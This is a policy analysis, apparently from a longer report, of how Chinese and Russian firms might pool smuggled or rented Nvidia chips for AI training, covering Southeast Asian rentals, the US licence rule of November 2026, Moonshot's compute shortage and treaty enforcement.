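The trade in smuggled chips is legal inside China, so a buyer there can install many batches in one hall without hiding them from the police. One company at the Shanghai centre evidently did not fear a raid, since it pledged to a bank a Blackwell rack that was barred from export to China.

Moving servers is also cheap compared with buying them. Take an owner with eight sites of 2,500 H100s each, who wants all 20,000 in one hall. Seven sites have to move, which means about 2,190 servers. At 150 kilograms each, the weight that sellers gave for a B200 server:

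**2,190 servers × 150 kg = about 330 tonnes**

That is fifteen or twenty lorry loads. At Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5 for eight sites, a run that takes 90 days across the linked sites would take 60 days in one hall. The owner would save time on the first run if the move meant losing less than 30 days of computing. If the true penalty is only 1.25, that limit drops to 18 days, and it might take two runs to make up the lost time.

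Moving chips into one hall also helps however few are moved. A hall of 15,000 chips gains from linking to a second site only if that site has more than about 2,200 chips, but even a single server adds its full speed once it is inside the hall.

The 20,000 chips would need about 25 megawatts before cooling. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 data centres in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. That is an average of roughly 24 megawatts each, so the cluster would fill an average Chinese data centre. If China has 466,000 smuggled chips, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, they would together draw about 600 megawatts, a fortieth of the national capacity. Much of that capacity is already in use, but the country has room for large clusters.

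Neither Beijing's directive to state-funded data centres nor its curbs on H200 imports stops a private company from gathering Nvidia servers that are already in China, though these measures may make private owners reluctant to advertise a hall full of them.

### What can still keep lots apart

The main obstacle to pooling is probably ownership. A university that buys one server wants it for its own researchers, and a start-up with 200 chips may need them every day. A developer could offer to buy or rent these machines, but it would have to pay more than they are worth to their current users.

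A building can also be short of power in a country that has plenty. Many older data halls supply less power to each cabinet than a single H100 server draws. An owner who can find only one or two megawatts in each city will have sites of about a thousand chips each.

Different chip models are harder to combine. Suppose an owner puts 1,000 A100s and 1,000 B200s on one network and gives every chip an equal share of each batch. The B200s then spend most of their time waiting for the A100s, which have about 0.315 times the speed of an H100:

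**2,000 chips × 0.315 = 630 H100-equivalents**

The B200s alone would deliver 2,500. Engineers can give the faster chips larger shares of the work, but many owners would use the A100s for something else. They can do that in the same building, so having different chip models is more a reason to run separate clusters than to use separate sites.

Finally, an owner who only wants to serve customers or run small experiments loses nothing by keeping chips apart.

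### Renting clusters in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have also rented large clusters abroad, where the chips could arrive lawfully. One of the clearest cases is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up developing AI for finance and health care. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 GB200 racks from the server maker Aivres for about $100 million. The racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

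**32 racks × 72 chips = 2,304 chips, or about 5,800 H100-equivalents**

Run in one place, these chips could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 17 days and GPT-4's in about three and a half months. Indosat bought them only after Aivres had found a tenant, INF Tech, and INF Tech had signed the contract. So the size of the order reflects what one customer wanted, and that customer was not one of China's leading model developers.

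Price may help explain the choice. The Indonesian racks cost about $43,000 per chip, while sellers in China were asking nearly $69,000 for each B200 in the summer of 2025. INF Tech pays rent, so its costs are different, but its landlord could buy Blackwell chips for over a third less than a Chinese buyer on the black market. Lawyers told the *Journal* that the arrangement was legal.

ByteDance's plans are much larger. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), again based on the *Journal*, reports that the company was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200s. These would have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, nearly a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If they all shared a network, they could perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. However,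 this was only a plan, and the article does not show that ByteDance would use all the systems for one training run.

The Decoder points out that these chips stay in Malaysia, unlike those that smugglers ship on to China. Megaspeed's data centers in the region seem to have served Chinese customers in the same way. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

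In December 2026 the *New York Times* published a wider count, based on investment filings, trade records and industry data. According to Faisal's summary, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (2026), companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into these companies. ByteDance and Alibaba are among the users, and according to another summary, Madata.GR's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), Chinese firms also use the sites to develop their AI systems.

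The figure of 29 indicates how common the practice is but not how many chips it involves, because a data centre with one small Chinese tenant counts the same as one that ByteDance fills. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) goes further in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, saying that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

Training abroad does not require a fast connection to China. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to build models there and bring them home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Fortune (2025). At about four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3 would take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. The data and the finished model each cross the border only once, whereas pooled sites have to exchange updates throughout the training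 run.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was aimed at this practice. Its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies applies in every country (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

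Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027. The department will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't end all renting. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which could matter a lot to ByteDance.

INF Tech's cluster is more than seven times the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s. Splitting a rental between connected sites doesn't avoid the threshold, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The law firm also notes that the department's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable, so some of those rentals may have been less clearly lawful than the customers thought.

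The effects came quickly. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in the region about a temporary halt in shipments. Asian data centres began approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and the hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. The 7% fall could have other causes, but the search for new customers suggests that Chinese companies had been more than a minor part of the data centres' business.

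### Moonshot's dependence on chips abroad

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, is the best test case for whether chips smuggled into China are enough. It released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026. Within three days it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

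Scattered chips can serve customers, so that shortage suggests Moonshot had too few chips in total, a problem that linking sites together would not fix. One copy of K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which requires the memory of at least 35 H100s. Any site with a hundred or so H100s could therefore have run the model for its own group of users without a fast link to other sites. If Moonshot had been able to get many such sites, it could have used them immediately.

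Moonshot then looked abroad. In early November it was reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which it dropped in the week the American rule came out, as The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported. At $7.19 an hour, $150 million would rent:

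**$150 million ÷ ($7.19 × 8,760 hours) = about 2,400 B300s for a year**

A longer contract would mean fewer chips, and a discount would mean more. But this deal, too, is for something like two thousand chips, not a few servers.

People familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, as The Business Times reported on 26 November. A crude model gives an idea of what that implies. Suppose the time between releases depends only on computing power:

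**months between releases = work per release ÷ (computing power at home + computing power abroad)**

If losing everything abroad at least doubles the interval, then at least half of Moonshot's computing power for new models was abroad. The true share could be higher, because the interval also depends on research and staff, and Moonshot would save its remaining chips for the most important work. But the sources are anonymous, and people close to a company have reason to complain about a rule that hurts it.

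The estimate suggests that smuggled clusters in China do not meet Moonshot's needs. The chips Moonshot has there may not be smuggled either, since Chinese companies also own domestic chips and lawfully bought A100s, H800s and H20s. However, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). If Kratsios was right, Moonshot had access to some of the best restricted chips and still expected to slow down by half without renting chips from foreign companies.

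This counts against the scattered-site view too. A company with many small sites at home could fall back on linking them, and a doubled interval suggests that Moonshot doesn't think it can. The size of its models makes that harder. Training by common methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold gradients and other working values as well as the model:

**2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 560 H100s for one copy**

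Careful engineering can reduce this, but in ordinary DiLoCo every site needs a full copy of the model. Sites with 200 H100s, which in theory gain a lot from pooling, could not train a model of K3's size this way.

If the American official's account of its Inner Mongolian cluster is right, DeepSeek, unlike Moonshot, had enough Blackwell chips at one site in China to train its latest model. Z.AI, another leading developer, is closer to Moonshot's position. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new limits on computing power could delay it until 2027, The Business Times reported. American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, had already delayed the model.

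Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Using a smaller model is another way to cope with a shortage of chips, and it requires neither a bigger data hall nor a link between small ones.

### China's public computing networks

China has public programmes to connect its computing centres. The best known, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022 and is meant to shift work from the crowded east to regions with cheap power. A network sends most of this work as whole jobs to whichever centre has spare capacity. This makes better use of scattered chips but does not combine them to train one model.

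In May 2022, Chinese researchers from the internet company Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, described Nebula-I, a system for training models across distant clusters linked by slow connections. They used it to pretrain a multilingual language model on two clusters. The American controls began five months later, so no smuggled chips can have been involved. The software was designed to combine GPUs with other kinds of AI processor, which is useful in China because the country is trying to replace Nvidia's chips.

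A more ambitious project relies on fast dedicated fibre. In December 2025 Chinese state media reported that a research network called the Future Network Test Facility could make computing centres up to 2,000 kilometres apart work together at about 98% of the efficiency of a single one. The figure comes from the network's builders. If it holds for large training runs, it supports using such fibre but is little evidence for or against low-communication methods.

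These projects show that Chinese engineers know how to train across sites and that the state is willing to pay for it, but they are poor evidence about smuggled chips. Beijing has told state-funded data centres to use domestic processors, so the public networks will increasingly connect machines from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The chips in those machines are slower than Nvidia's best and in short supply, so their users may come to need linked sites even if owners of smuggled Nvidia servers never do.

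### If the host government enforced a limit

The case for gathering chips in one large data centre depends on the government tolerating it, and some proposed treaties would require governments to intervene. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft agreement that would have governments monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under such an agreement, China would have to police its own data centres.

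A hall with thousands of chips would be a serious risk for its owner under such an agreement. It needs megawatts of power, a landlord, technicians and often a lender, and any of them could lead inspectors to it. Reporters found the Shanghai servers through loan filings, without the help of the Chinese state. An owner who wanted to break the limit might accept using 1.5 or 2 times as much computing power to avoid keeping all the chips in one building. Low-communication training would then matter much more than it does now, and a limit on the size of single sites would not be enough.

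Small sites could be discovered too. Each has its own staff and neighbours, so every additional site gives inspectors another chance to find something. A determined government can also count linked sites together, as the American rule already does.

Even without a treaty, Beijing could begin to seize smuggled Nvidia chips to protect its own chipmakers. Its present measures fall well short of that, but they show that its tolerance of the chips is a policy it could change.

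### Russia's smaller holdings

Pooling has less to offer a country with few chips in total. Russia is an example. In 2021, before the war in Ukraine cut off supplies, the internet company Yandex listed three supercomputers with 3,776 A100s between them. That is about 1,190 H100-equivalents. If the three machines are in different places, the penalty for linking them would be about 1.24:

**1,190 ÷ 1.24 = 960 H100-equivalents**

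Yandex's three clusters together would need about 100 days to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The largest alone, with 1,592 A100s, would need a little over six months. Pooling would nearly double the compute Yandex could put into a training run of a given length, but a 100-day run would still only match a model from 2024.

Smuggling may have brought more chips into Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there in five months, for about $300 million. That is about $270,000 per server, close to the prices in the American cases, so the servers probably contained H100s or comparable chips. At eight chips each, they would hold about 8,900 chips.

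| If 8,900 H100s were in | Chips in one place that would do as well | Time to match GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One hall | 8,900 | 10 weeks |
| Ten equal sites, linked | 5,700 | 15 weeks |
| Ten equal sites, not linked | 890 | Almost 2 years |

Linking ten sites would significantly increase what Russia could train, and the proportional gain would be larger than for most Chinese owners of big halls. But even with every chip in one hall, a 90-day run would reach only about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over a quarter of the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.
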